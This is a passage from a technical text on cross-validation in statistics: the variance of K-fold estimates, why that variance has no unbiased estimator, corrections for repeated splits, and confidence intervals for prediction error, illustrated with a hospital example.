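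Cross-validation can't get around this limit. A very simple test comes close to the best possible power for large samples. It divides the data into separate batches of $n + 1$ records, and in each batch it fits a model to $n$ records and tests it on the last. The only way to gain power is to have many times more data than the training size of interest. A team could reach that ratio by asking about training sets of 20 patients instead of 800, but a model trained on 20 patients is usually worse. The limit doesn't apply to evaluating a single fitted model, for which a hold-out set is enough.

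If an algorithm is stable enough, testing one model is as good as testing the algorithm. Luo and Barber measure stability by $\beta_1$, the average change in the loss on a new record after removing one training record. They show that the average distance between conditional and expected error is at most $2n\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, this distance goes to zero, so models trained on different training sets usually have nearly the same error.

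If the stability condition only requires $\beta_1$ to be below $2B/n$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, the limit on power is the same as without any condition. The flawed algorithm also illustrates why. Removing a record changes its behaviour only if that record was the only one of the rare kind. The probability of this is below one in 10,000 for any given record, so the flaw adds less than 0.0001 to $\beta_1$, while the condition for 800 records allows 0.0025.

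Real algorithms seldom have such a trap, and a researcher who assumes that performance changes smoothly with the training data can learn a lot from cross-validation. But the assumption is not always safe, as the loss spikes in two of the ten largest PolyPythias models show.

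## The variance of cross-validation and why it has no unbiased estimator

Suppose the hospital team runs ten-fold cross-validation on its 1,000 patients and gets an error of 20%. If the 1,000 losses were independent, the binomial formula would give a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. But the losses are not independent, because patients in the same fold are tested with the same fitted model, and patients in different folds help to train each other's models. The true standard error depends on how strongly the losses are correlated, and a single run of cross-validation provides little information about that correlation.

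### One variance and two covariances

Let $e_i$ be the loss on record $i$ when its fold is held out, and let each of the $K$ folds contain $m = n/K$ records. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, assume that the records are i.i.d. and that their order doesn't affect the fitted model. By symmetry, the covariances between the losses can then take only three values:

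- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single loss.

- $\omega$ is the covariance of two losses in the same fold, which come from the same model.

- $\gamma$ is the covariance of two losses in different folds. Their models share most of their training data, and each record helped to train the model that predicts the other.

The variance of the average is the sum of all $n^2$ covariances divided by $n^2$. The sum contains $n$ variances, $n(m-1)$ same-fold pairs and $n(n-m)$ different-fold pairs, so

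$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

Even tiny covariances matter because there are so many pairs of losses. For the hospital, $\sigma^2$ is 0.16. If $\omega$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.0001, the correlation between two losses would be less than 0.001, but the standard error would rise from 1.26 to 1.61 points.

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three contributions by simulating ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 features. In small samples, $\gamma$ contributed a large part of the variance. In large samples, almost all of it came from $\sigma^2$, because every training set gave nearly the same model. They then replaced about 5% of the records with outliers, whose features and noise had 100 times the usual variance. With these outliers, the contributions of $\gamma$ and $\sigma^2$ were of the same order, even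 with 20 training records per feature.

### The impossibility argument

Could the team estimate this variance from its 1,000 losses? Bengio and Grandvalet consider any formula that can be expanded as a power series in the losses. They show that only products of two losses are useful, since terms of any other order have expected values that don't appear in the variance. That leaves the quadratic estimators,

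$$\hat\theta = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, e_i e_j.$$

The expected value of $e_i e_j$ is the covariance of the two losses plus $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the expected loss. Let $a$ be the total weight on squared losses, $b$ the total weight on same-fold pairs and $c$ the total weight on different-fold pairs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = a(\sigma^2 + \mu^2) + b(\omega + \mu^2) + c(\gamma + \mu^2).$$

An unbiased estimator has to match the variance for all possible values of $\mu$, $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$. The variance doesn't contain $\mu^2$, so the weights must cancel it: $a + b + c = 0$. But matching the other three terms requires

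$$a + b + c = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{m-1}{n} + \frac{n-m}{n} = 1.$$

No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. Leave-one-out has no same-fold pairs, but its weights $1/n$ and $(n-1)/n$ also sum to one, so its variance has no unbiased estimator either.

The variance of $\hat R$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\hat R^2] - \mu^2$, and it is hard to estimate without bias because the mean $\mu$ is unknown. The team can estimate $\mathbb{E}[\hat R^2]$ without bias by squaring its result. To estimate $\mu^2$, it would need to multiply two independent estimates of $\mu$, but it has only one data set. For example, suppose that all the losses tend to be a little higher on some samples of patients and a little lower on others. Any one run then looks like a run from a slightly harder or easier problem with no such shifts, so the team can't tell from its 1,000 losses how large the shifts are.

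Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't provide an unbiased estimator of the variance, because the second run uses the same patients. Using fold averages instead of individual losses doesn't provide one either. Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, give a shorter version of the argument for any set of scores with a common but unknown mean, variance and pairwise covariance.

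### What remains possible

The theorem rules out any estimator that uses only the held-out losses of one K-fold run and is unbiased for every distribution. Bengio and Grandvalet add that the bias is not guaranteed to be small, because $\omega$ can lie anywhere between 0 and $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma$ can also be as high as $\sigma^2$.

An estimator can still be consistent, meaning that its error becomes negligible relative to the true variance as the data grow. It can also be conservative, deliberately overstating the variance, or unbiased under an extra assumption. If the team had $K$ independent training sets, each with its own independent test set, $\gamma$ would be zero, the third matching condition would disappear, and an unbiased estimator would exist. Two-fold cross-validation doesn't provide this independence, even though its two training sets share no records, because each half is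 the test set for the model trained on the other.

Many analysts estimate the variance of the cross-validation result by dividing the sample variance of the $K$ fold averages by $K$, which would be correct if the folds were independent. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, shows that the bias of this estimator is exactly $-\gamma$. In the example with covariances of 0.0001, the hospital would on average get a standard error of about 1.26 points instead of 1.61. Yousef also derived a more principled estimator for the area under the ROC curve (the c-statistic), based on how much the result changes when one record gets slightly more weight. In simulations, the simple estimators that ignore the covariance between folds worked better. A biased estimator can therefore be more useful, but its user needs some reason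 to believe that $\gamma$ is small.

### Repeated random splits

Suppose the team averages the scores from $S$ random splits. Every split score has the same variance $\sigma_S^2$, and every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$. Nadeau and Bengio showed in 2003 that the variance of the average then has the same form as for repeated training runs that share some of their choices:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_S) = \sigma_S^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{S}\right).$$

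However many splits the team runs, the variance can't fall below $\rho\,\sigma_S^2$. This floor exists because all the splits reuse the same records.

The sample variance $s^2$ of the split scores can't reveal the floor. Correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, so $s^2$ estimates only $(1-\rho)\sigma_S^2$. Dividing the formula above by this quantity gives the factor by which to multiply $s^2$:

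$$\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/S}{1-\rho} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the test fraction, $n_{\text{test}}/n$, which would be its value if the losses didn't depend on the training set. Two random test sets that each contain 10% of the records share on average a tenth of their members, so their scores would have a correlation of 0.1. The corrected variance is then

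$$\left(\frac{1}{S} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2.$$

For ten splits with 90% of the records used for training, the factor is $1/10 + 1/9 \approx 0.211$ instead of 0.1. This makes the variance 2.11 times the naive one and the standard error about 1.45 times as large. The corrected t-test for comparing two algorithms uses the same factor.

For the hospital, each split has 100 test patients, and the split scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The table shows how the two standard errors change if the approximation holds.

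| Random 90/10 splits | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 points | 1.74 points |
| 30 | 0.69 points | 1.44 points |
| 100 | 0.38 points | 1.32 points |
| 1,000 | 0.12 points | 1.27 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.26 points |

The naive standard error shrinks towards zero, so an analyst with enough computing time could make any result look precise. The corrected one levels off at 1.26 points, the binomial standard error for 1,000 patients.

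Nadeau and Bengio described the formula with the true $\rho$ as an unbiased estimator. Afendras and Markatou object that a formula containing an unknown quantity isn't an estimator, and that inserting even an unbiased estimate of $\rho$ would generally make the result biased. Replacing $\rho$ with the test fraction makes the correction a reasonable approximation, whose quality depends on the learning algorithm.

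### An unbiased estimator for small training sets

An unbiased variance estimator does exist for a related scheme. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, average the error over every way to choose $g$ training records and a test record from the data. An average of the same function over all subsets of a given size is called a U-statistic. This average has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators of the expected error at training size $g$.

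Its variance also has an unbiased estimator if

$$n \ge 2g + 2.$$

One evaluation uses $g + 1$ records, $g$ for training and one for testing. If the data contain at least twice that many, the analyst can run two evaluations on separate records and multiply the results. Because the two results are independent, their product is an unbiased estimate of $\mu^2$, which a K-fold run can't provide. Averaging these products over all pairs of separate subsets gives the U-statistic for $\mu^2$, and pairs that overlap by one or more records give estimates of the remaining terms of the variance.

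The condition requires a small training set. With 1,000 patients, the hospital can train on at most 499, compared with 900 in ten-fold cross-validation. Even two-fold cross-validation, which trains on 500, misses the condition by two patients. If the hospital's expected error followed the curve $0.10 + 1/\sqrt{n}$ from the earlier example, training on 499 patients would overstate the final model's error by 1.3 points, while training on 900 would overstate it by less than 0.2. The team would have an unbiased estimate of the variance, but the error estimate itself would have a bias as large as its standard error.

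Computing the averages exactly is also infeasible, because there are about $10^{299}$ ways to choose 499 of 1,000 patients. In practice, the analyst has to approximate them with a random selection of subsets. The theory also requires a deterministic learning algorithm, and its large-sample results hold when the training size stays fixed as the total data grow. The method therefore suits a researcher who has plenty of records and wants to know how an algorithm performs on small training sets.

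### The two roles of each record

More recently, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) examines how much each record contributes to the variance. In this account, a record influences the estimate both in its validation role, by adding its own loss when it is held out, and in its training role, by helping to fit the models that predict other records. For example, a patient whose recorded diagnosis is wrong is hard to predict and may also make the models worse for other patients.

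They define a number for each role. The validation influence $\ell^*_i$ is the expected loss on record $i$, averaged over training sets. The training influence $\phi_i$ is the change in a model's expected error from having record $i$ in its training set, multiplied by the size of that set. The weight $v_i$ is the record's share of all validation uses across the splits, and $w_i$ is its share of all training uses. Both sets of weights sum to one. The cross-validation estimate is then

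$$\hat R = \mu + \sum_i v_i(\ell^*_i - \mu) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i + \text{joint effects},$$

where the last term contains everything that depends on two or more records in combination. Since the records are independent, the variance for a given set of splits is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2 + \sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\sigma_{VT}\sum_i v_i w_i + \text{joint terms}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the variances of the two influences and $\sigma_{VT}$ is their covariance. O'Connell and Speiser also write out the joint terms, which makes the formula exact at every sample size for any scheme whose training sets are all the same size. For many models the joint terms shrink faster than $1/n$, so the first three terms give the first-order variance.

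In K-fold cross-validation, every record is tested once and used for training $K-1$ times. All the weights are therefore $1/n$, and the first-order variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_{VT}}{n}.$$

Random splits give unequal weights. With ten random 90/10 splits, a given patient has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of never being tested, while others are tested two or three times. If $p$ is the training fraction and $q$ the test fraction, the imbalance adds

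$$\frac{p^2\sigma_V^2 + q^2\sigma_T^2 - 2pq\,\sigma_{VT}}{pq\,nS}$$

to the variance. If the training influences are negligible, ten random splits have 1.9 times the variance of ten-fold cross-validation for the same number of fits. This is the difference between 1.74 and 1.26 points in the table above.

### Sampling variance and split noise

O'Connell and Speiser also divide the total variance by source. Sampling variance comes from which patients are in the data, and it would remain even after averaging over all possible splits. The rest is split noise. Schemes with the same training size have the same sampling variance and differ only in their split noise. K-fold has no split noise at first order, so it is optimal to that order among schemes with its training size.

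Repeating K-fold cross-validation $R$ times divides the remaining split noise by $R$ and leaves the sampling variance unchanged. The spread of the repeated estimates therefore measures only split noise. If the hospital reran its ten-fold cross-validation 20 times and got errors between 19.7% and 20.3%, this would show that the division into folds hardly matters, but a different sample of 1,000 patients could still change the result by several percentage points.

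The usual variance estimate, the sample variance of the held-out losses divided by $n$, estimates $\sigma_V^2/n$ and omits the formula's other terms, $(\sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_{VT})/n$, whose sum can be positive or negative. If the algorithm minimizes the same smooth loss that the team reports, the omitted part vanishes in large samples, because small changes to a model at the minimum have almost no effect on its expected loss. This applies to a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log loss, but generally not to the same regression scored by the Brier score.

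The Nadeau and Bengio correction is exact at first order in the same matched case. In general, it is exact at first order only when $2p\,\sigma_{VT} = (q-p)\,\sigma_T^2$, and otherwise it can overestimate or underestimate the variance.

To test the theory, O'Connell and Speiser simulated 100,000 data sets for each setting and fitted a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of nearby records. Across 51 combinations of metric, scheme and sample size, the measured variance ranged from 0.8% below the predicted variance to 6% above it. These predictions included the joint effects of pairs; without those effects, they were off by up to 23%. For the Brier score, the part that the usual estimate omits made up 45% of the first-order variance.

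### Is leave-one-out highly variable?

Analysts have long believed that leave-one-out has a high variance. They argue that its training sets are almost identical, so its losses are highly correlated, and averaging correlated losses reduces their variance only a little. On this view, using five or ten folds is a compromise between this variance and the bias from smaller training sets.

But the first-order variance above doesn't contain $K$. Two-fold cross-validation shows why the argument from overlap fails. Its two training sets share no records, but half of all pairs of losses come from the same model. Each model is trained on only $n/2$ records, so each record has more influence on it, and the training influences give each same-model pair a covariance of $2\sigma_T^2/n$. In leave-one-out, practically all pairs come from different models with nearly the same training data, and each pair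 has a covariance of about $\sigma_T^2/n$. The average over all pairs is therefore the same in both schemes, $\sigma_T^2/n$. The contribution of $\sigma_{VT}$ is also the same in both.

Leave-one-out has no split noise, since there is only one way to leave out each record once. O'Connell and Speiser prove that if the sampling variance doesn't rise with the training size, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme, up to terms smaller than $1/n^2$. In their simulations with 250 records, the variance for squared error and the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out.

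These results hold only under certain conditions. The number of folds can matter if the fitting procedure depends on the full sample size, as when an analyst sets a penalty for all 1,000 patients and applies it unchanged to smaller training sets. The joint effects also need to be small, and they may not be if a prediction depends on only a few training records, as with the nearest-record rule. O'Connell and Speiser give examples in which the ordering reverses, though they consider these cases atypical. Their main simulations used a smooth method on data with two features, so there is less evidence for unstable methods such as deep decision trees. The old belief seems wrong as a general rule, but leave-one-out may still be a poor choice for particular algorithms.

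It is also unsuitable for the c-statistic, which compares the predictions for a sick and a healthy patient. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only patients in the same fold. If 300 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are sick, there are 210,000 possible pairs, but ten folds with equal class shares compare only 21,000 of them. More folds mean fewer pairs and more split noise, and in the simulations five folds had a lower variance than ten. Leave-one-out, which has one patient per fold, compares no pairs. Paired K-fold holds out every combination of a fold of sick patients and a fold of healthy ones, so it compares every pair once but takes $K^2$ fits.

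### The gain from more splits

Eve and colleagues measured how much precision each additional split adds. They define the sample gain of $S$ splits as the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to match the precision of the average over those splits. With a gain of 5, the average over splits with test sets of 200 patients is as precise as a single test on 1,000.

The gain includes only evaluation noise, because Eve and colleagues subtract each fitted model's error on a very large separate data set, which removes differences in quality between the models. The gain therefore measures how precisely cross-validation estimates the average conditional error of the models it fitted, not how far that average is from the algorithm's expected error.

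If the losses didn't depend on the training data, the gain would follow from the test fraction $t$ alone:

$$G_S = \frac{S}{1 + (S-1)\,t}.$$

When the usual 20% of records are held out for testing, this value is 2.8 after five splits and 4.2 after 20, and it never exceeds 5. In simulated regressions with 1,000 training records, two of the four algorithms followed this pattern almost exactly.

| Algorithm | Gain after 20 splits | Gain after 200 splits |
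|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | about 10 |
| Regression on random features | 8.6 | about 15 |

The last two algorithms draw new random weights or features for every fit. Their models often make different errors on the same record, so testing that record again with another model adds information. On real data, Eve and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect cancer in tissue scans and language models to predict the star ratings of reviews. Gains on these tasks reached about 11 after 20 splits.

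Retraining on a fixed split is less effective. It changes nothing if the algorithm is deterministic. Otherwise, it averages out the errors specific to one fit but not the effect of testing on those particular records.

Each split costs another fit, so Eve and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early:

1. Run three random splits, or five for a less noisy reading.

2. For each pair of splits, find the records that both held out, and compute the correlation between the two models' losses on those records.

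3. Average the correlations over the pairs and multiply by the test fraction. The result is called the redundancy.

4. Stop if the redundancy is high, and consider more splits if it is low.

The formula above approximately predicts the gain if the redundancy replaces $t$. With a test fraction of 20% and a loss correlation of 0.9, the redundancy is 0.18 and 20 splits should give a gain of about 4.5. If the correlation is 0.3 instead, the gain should be about 9.3.

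The rule sorts algorithms fairly well but does not predict the gain of a single study precisely. On 243 simulated configurations that Eve and colleagues had reserved for this check, the redundancy after three splits correlated at −0.65 with the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits. No run in the highest third for redundancy reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. The rule requires test sets of at least four or five records and a metric that averages over records, so it doesn't work for the c-statistic.

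### More folds or more repetitions?

Eve and colleagues recommend splitting repeatedly. O'Connell and Speiser advise analysts with a limited computing budget to run cross-validation once, with as many folds as the budget permits. With a budget of 20 fits, the hospital could follow Eve and colleagues by using 20 random splits or four repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, or follow O'Connell and Speiser by running 20-fold cross-validation once.

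Part of the disagreement arises because Eve and colleagues mainly used random splits, which begin with a lot of split noise. One ordinary five-fold run tests every record once, and for a stable algorithm it should already have a gain of about 5, which ridge regression needed around 200 random splits to reach. Repeating the five-fold run would add almost nothing. In the simplest case O'Connell and Speiser work out, the model predicts the average outcome and the loss is squared error. Their formulas for this case imply that split noise makes up only about 0.1% of the variance of one five-fold run on 1,000 normally distributed outcomes.

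But this can't explain why the neural network reached a gain of 10, twice what testing every record once would provide. O'Connell and Speiser's theory fixes the random seeds or averages over them, and their advice on folds assumes that the joint effects of records are small. If retraining changes many individual predictions, neither assumption describes an actual run. Each record then gets a noisy loss from a single model, however many folds there are. Suppose that two models' losses on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. Four repetitions of five-fold cross-validation would reduce the evaluation noise to roughly $0.5 + 0.5/4 \approx 63\%$ of its value for one run. A single run of 20 folds requires as many fits but would leave the noise about the same. O'Connell and Speiser also note that repetition reduces the variance noticeably when the joint effects are as large as the first-order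 terms.

For an average loss such as the error rate, it is therefore sensible to start with one K-fold run instead of random splits. If the algorithm is deterministic and stable, the team can use any extra computing time for more folds, which also reduces the pessimistic bias. If it is a neural network or another method whose predictions change from fit to fit, the team can repeat the run once with new folds and new seeds. Every patient then has two held-out losses, and their correlation shows whether further repetitions are worth the computation.

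## Confidence intervals for prediction error

The hospital team wants to report a 95% interval around its ten-fold cross-validation error of 20%. It has 1,000 losses and an average for each of the ten folds. There are two simple ways to compute a standard error from these, and both usually give a value that is too small.

### Naive standard errors

Many papers report the standard deviation of the fold scores after a plus-or-minus sign, as in "20% ± 4%". The 4% measures how much the error varies between test sets of 100 patients. It is not the standard error of the average over ten folds, and it changes with the number of folds. With the same patients, it would be about 2.8 points for five folds and 40 points for leave-one-out, where every fold score is either 0 or 1.

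Analysts who want the standard error of the average divide by $\sqrt K$. Others ignore the folds and pool the $n$ losses. If $\hat R_k$ is the error in fold $k$ and $e_i$ the loss on record $i$, the two formulas are

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{folds}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat R_k - \hat R)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - \hat R)^2}.$$

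For the hospital, the fold formula and the pooled formula each give about 1.26 points. The fold formula treats the fold averages as independent, and the pooled formula treats all the losses as independent. Both leave out the covariance between folds, which has no unbiased estimator from a single run.

The fold formula is also less reliable with few folds, because it estimates a standard deviation from only five or ten numbers. Even if five folds were independent, an interval of 1.96 standard errors would cover the true value only 88% of the time. The correct multiplier, from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, is 2.78.

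### How often naive intervals miss

Bates and colleagues tested the pooled formula on simulated data sets with 90 records and 1,000 features, four of which affected the outcome. The best possible classifier had an error of 20%. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The resulting intervals missed the model's true error 31% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

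The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. This accounts for practically all the excess misses, since a normal interval that narrow would miss 31% of the time even without any bias. The underestimate comes from a slight dependence between losses. With 90 records, an average correlation of about 0.02 is enough to multiply the variance by 2.65.

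Roth measured the coverage of the fold formula on real data, using the c-statistic, five folds and a multiplier of 1.96. Roth set aside half of each data set, ran cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the interval contained the c-statistic on the held-out half. Each of the three algorithms had usable results for between 1,774 and 1,850 data sets. The nominal 95% intervals contained the held-out c-statistic only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the t-distribution's multiplier raised coverage to 70%.

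These percentages make the intervals look worse than they are, because the reference value is also an estimate. It comes from as many records as the cross-validation estimate, so it is probably about as noisy, and the difference between two equally noisy independent estimates has $\sqrt 2$ times the standard error of either. A calibrated 95% normal interval would therefore contain the reference value only about 83% of the time. With five independent folds and a multiplier of 1.96, this would fall to about 76%. The remaining drop to 55% is still large and probably comes from dependence between the folds.

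In a second comparison, on 1,761 data sets, Roth found that coverage was highest, at about 87%, for intervals that use the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by $\sqrt K$. Roth recommends these intervals, but their width depends on the number of folds, so an analyst could double the width by using 20 folds instead of five.

The same comparison included a bootstrap that reran the whole cross-validation on resampled data. Its coverage was 67% for logistic regression and 22% for decision trees. Roth attributes the low coverage for trees to their instability. A likelier cause is that a bootstrap sample contains several copies of many records, and cross-validation puts copies of the same record in both the training and test folds. A deep tree memorizes those records, so its scores are too high and the interval is centered on the wrong value.

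### An interval from one held-out test set

Hold-out avoids the dependence between folds. The team fits one model to the training data and computes the ordinary standard error from the test losses. By the central limit theorem, the resulting interval covers that model's conditional error if the test set is large enough and its records are independent. For the hospital, a 90/10 split leaves 100 test patients and gives an interval of ±7.8 points, compared with ±2.5 points for the naive interval from ten-fold cross-validation.

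If the team refits the model on all 1,000 patients, the hold-out interval no longer has an exact guarantee. With a 90/10 split, the tested model is closer to the final model than with a 50/50 split, but the interval is wider.

### Central limit theorems for cross-validation

In 2020, Bayle and colleagues proved that, for stable algorithms, the pooled formula gives valid intervals in large samples for a different target, the K-fold test error. This is the average conditional error of the $K$ models fitted during cross-validation.

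Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, explains the core of the argument. Let $\bar L(z)$ be the loss on a record $z$, averaged over training sets. The estimate differs from its target by

$$\hat R - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{K-fold}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[e_i - \mathrm{Err}(D_{-k(i)})\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\bar L(z_i) - \mathbb{E}\,\bar L(Z)\big].$$

If one fold's training set produces a bad model, its held-out losses and conditional error both rise, and the increases largely cancel in the difference. The remaining difference reflects how hard the held-out records are compared with an average record. For a stable algorithm, this relative difficulty hardly depends on which model makes the predictions, so the right-hand side is an average of independent terms, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to it.

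The stability condition concerns the loss on a new record minus the model's conditional error. Let $\Delta_n$ be the expected squared change in this difference when one training record is replaced by another. The theorem requires

$$n\,\Delta_n \to 0.$$

In linear regression with a fixed number of features, replacing a record typically changes predictions by order $1/n$, so $\Delta_n$ is of order $1/n^2$ and the condition holds. The nearest-record rule does not satisfy the condition when outcomes are noisy. Its prediction changes only if the old or new record is the nearest one. This happens with probability about $2/n$, but the change is then large, so $n\,\Delta_n$ stays roughly constant. According to Fava, Lei's 2025 work on cross-validation relies on the same condition and discusses how to verify it for particular algorithms, usually under additional assumptions about the data and tuning.

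Bayle and colleagues offer a second variance estimate, which is the sample variance of the losses within each fold, averaged over the folds. It does not work for leave-one-out, where each fold has only one loss.

The interval that missed 31% of the time in the simulation is practically the same as the one that Bayle and colleagues proved valid. The two results are compatible because the simulation counted how often the interval missed the final model's conditional error, and Bates and colleagues point out that the stability condition may fail in small samples or with many features.

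Austern and Zhou, also in 2020, proved a central limit theorem for the expected error at the training size used in cross-validation, $n(K-1)/K$. This target is fixed, so the variance must include the effect each record has on the models it helps to train. Their estimate works as follows:

1. Split the data into two halves and run cross-validation on the first half.

2. Replace the first record of that half with the first record of the other half, and run cross-validation again.

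3. Do the same for every other record, replacing one at a time, and add up the squared changes in the estimated error.

4. Multiply the sum by $n/4$ and take the square root. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the standard error.

The original formula had $n/2$ in the last step. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that this makes the standard error too large by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and they confirmed it in a simulated linear regression with 500 to 10,000 records. The correction also explains why the original intervals were about 1.4 times too wide in experiments by Bates and colleagues. The corrected method still requires a lot of computation, with about 2,500 model fits for five folds and 1,000 patients.

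Fava's theorem covers cases where the dependence between folds persists in large samples. In two-fold cross-validation, each fold's estimate differs from the conditional error of its own model. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between these two differences after each is divided by the spread of its model's losses. The usual standard error must then be multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.3 would make the interval 14% wider.

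The theorem needs less stability than the earlier ones. For bounded losses, it needs only $\sqrt n\,\Delta_n \to 0$, measured on the same scale, which the nearest-record rule satisfies. But it also requires a locality condition: the dependence that one record creates between the folds must be almost unrelated to the dependence that another creates. This is natural for methods that predict from similar records, because replacing a 70-year-old patient mostly affects predictions for patients of about that age. It may fail for a parametric model, in which one record can shift every prediction. Fava estimates the correlation by resampling, and the resulting intervals had close to nominal coverage in simulations with random forests and neural networks. The method is mainly useful for comparing two models, where the stability condition of the earlier theorems often fails.

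### Nested cross-validation for intervals

Bates and colleagues wanted an interval for the final model's conditional error, so they set out to estimate the mean squared difference between that error and its cross-validation estimate. The true error is unknown, but a held-out fold provides an unbiased estimate of it.

Let $T$ be the data without one fold, $\hat R_{\text{in}}$ a cross-validation estimate computed entirely within $T$, and $\hat R_{\text{out}}$ the average loss on the held-out fold of the model fitted to $T$. Given $T$, the noise in $\hat R_{\text{out}}$ has mean zero, so the squared differences add up:

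$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_{\text{in}} - \hat R_{\text{out}})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_{\text{in}} - \mathrm{Err}(T))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_{\text{out}} - \mathrm{Err}(T))^2\big].$$

The left-hand side is observable, and the last term is the ordinary sampling variance of a hold-out estimate. Subtracting one from the other gives the mean squared error of cross-validation on $T$. The procedure is:

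1. Divide the data into $K$ folds and set one aside.

2. Run cross-validation on the other $K-1$ folds to get $\hat R_{\text{in}}$.

3. Fit a model to those $K-1$ folds and test it on the fold set aside. This gives $\hat R_{\text{out}}$ and the sample variance $s^2$ of its $m$ losses.

4. Compute $(\hat R_{\text{in}} - \hat R_{\text{out}})^2 - s^2/m$.

5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, and average the results.

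6. Multiply the average by $(K-1)/K$ to adjust for the smaller sample, and take the square root as the standard error.

Many repetitions are necessary because step 4 subtracts one large number from another. Suppose the inner estimate for the hospital is 20.5% and the held-out fold of 100 patients has an error of 24%. The squared difference is about 12 squared percentage points, but the sampling variance is about 18, so this fold contributes −6. The true mean squared error is probably around 2. To prevent absurd results, the method restricts the standard error to between the naive pooled value and $\sqrt K$ times that value.

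The centre of the interval also needs a correction, because the inner models train on only $K-2$ folds. The method subtracts an estimated bias of $\big(1 + \frac{K-2}{K}\big)(\hat R_{\text{NCV}} - \hat R_{\text{CV}})$, where $\hat R_{\text{NCV}}$ is the average of the inner estimates and $\hat R_{\text{CV}}$ is the ordinary cross-validation estimate. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues noticed that the published software raises the first factor to the power 1.5, although the paper's formula does not.

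Bates and colleagues proved that their estimate of the mean squared error is unbiased, but they did not prove that the interval reaches its nominal coverage. In linear regression, an interval for the conditional error is still possible even though cross-validation does not track that error, but it has to be wider than an interval for the expected error.

Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count $K(K+1)/2$ model fits per repetition of nested cross-validation, since a model trained without two given folds can be used when either one is the outer fold. With five folds and the 200 repetitions that the method's inventors suggest, the total is 3,000 fits.

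For some models, Cao and Stringer reduce this to a single fit. In ridge regression and spline smoothing, the predictions on the training data are a fixed matrix $H$ times the outcomes. The errors on a held-out group $I$ then follow from the full model's errors on the same records:

$$y_I - \hat f^{(-I)}(x_I) = (I_m - H_{II})^{-1}\big(y_I - \hat f(x_I)\big),$$

where $I_m$ is an identity matrix of matching size and $H_{II}$ the part of $H$ that belongs to the group. For a single record with a diagonal value of 0.2 in $H$ and an error of 2, the held-out error would be $2/0.8 = 2.5$. Applying the formula to every fold and every pair of folds gives the whole nested interval. The shortcut requires squared error and a fixed penalty, so it is no help with decision trees or neural networks.

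### Corrected resampling intervals

The corrected resampled-t interval, which uses Nadeau and Bengio's variance correction, requires less computation. Its half-width is their corrected standard error multiplied by the 97.5% quantile of a t-distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, where $S$ is the number of random splits. With 25 random 90/10 splits, the hospital's interval would be about plus or minus 3.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the naive interval and 7.8 for a single hold-out. No theorem establishes which error the interval covers.

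Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a method called conservative-Z. (Roth uses the same name for the undivided standard deviation of the fold scores.) Nadeau and Bengio's method randomly divides the data in half, averages the scores from several random splits within each half, and takes the difference between the two averages. Since the halves share no records, half the squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of such an average at sample size $n/2$. The method averages this estimate over several divisions and uses the result as the variance of the estimate from the full data. The full data normally give a more precise estimate than half the data, so the interval tends to be too wide.

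### Bootstrap intervals

Efron and Tibshirani derived a standard error for the out-of-bag error by measuring how the estimate changes when one record gets slightly more weight. For the .632+ estimate, they rescaled this standard error by the ratio of the two error estimates.

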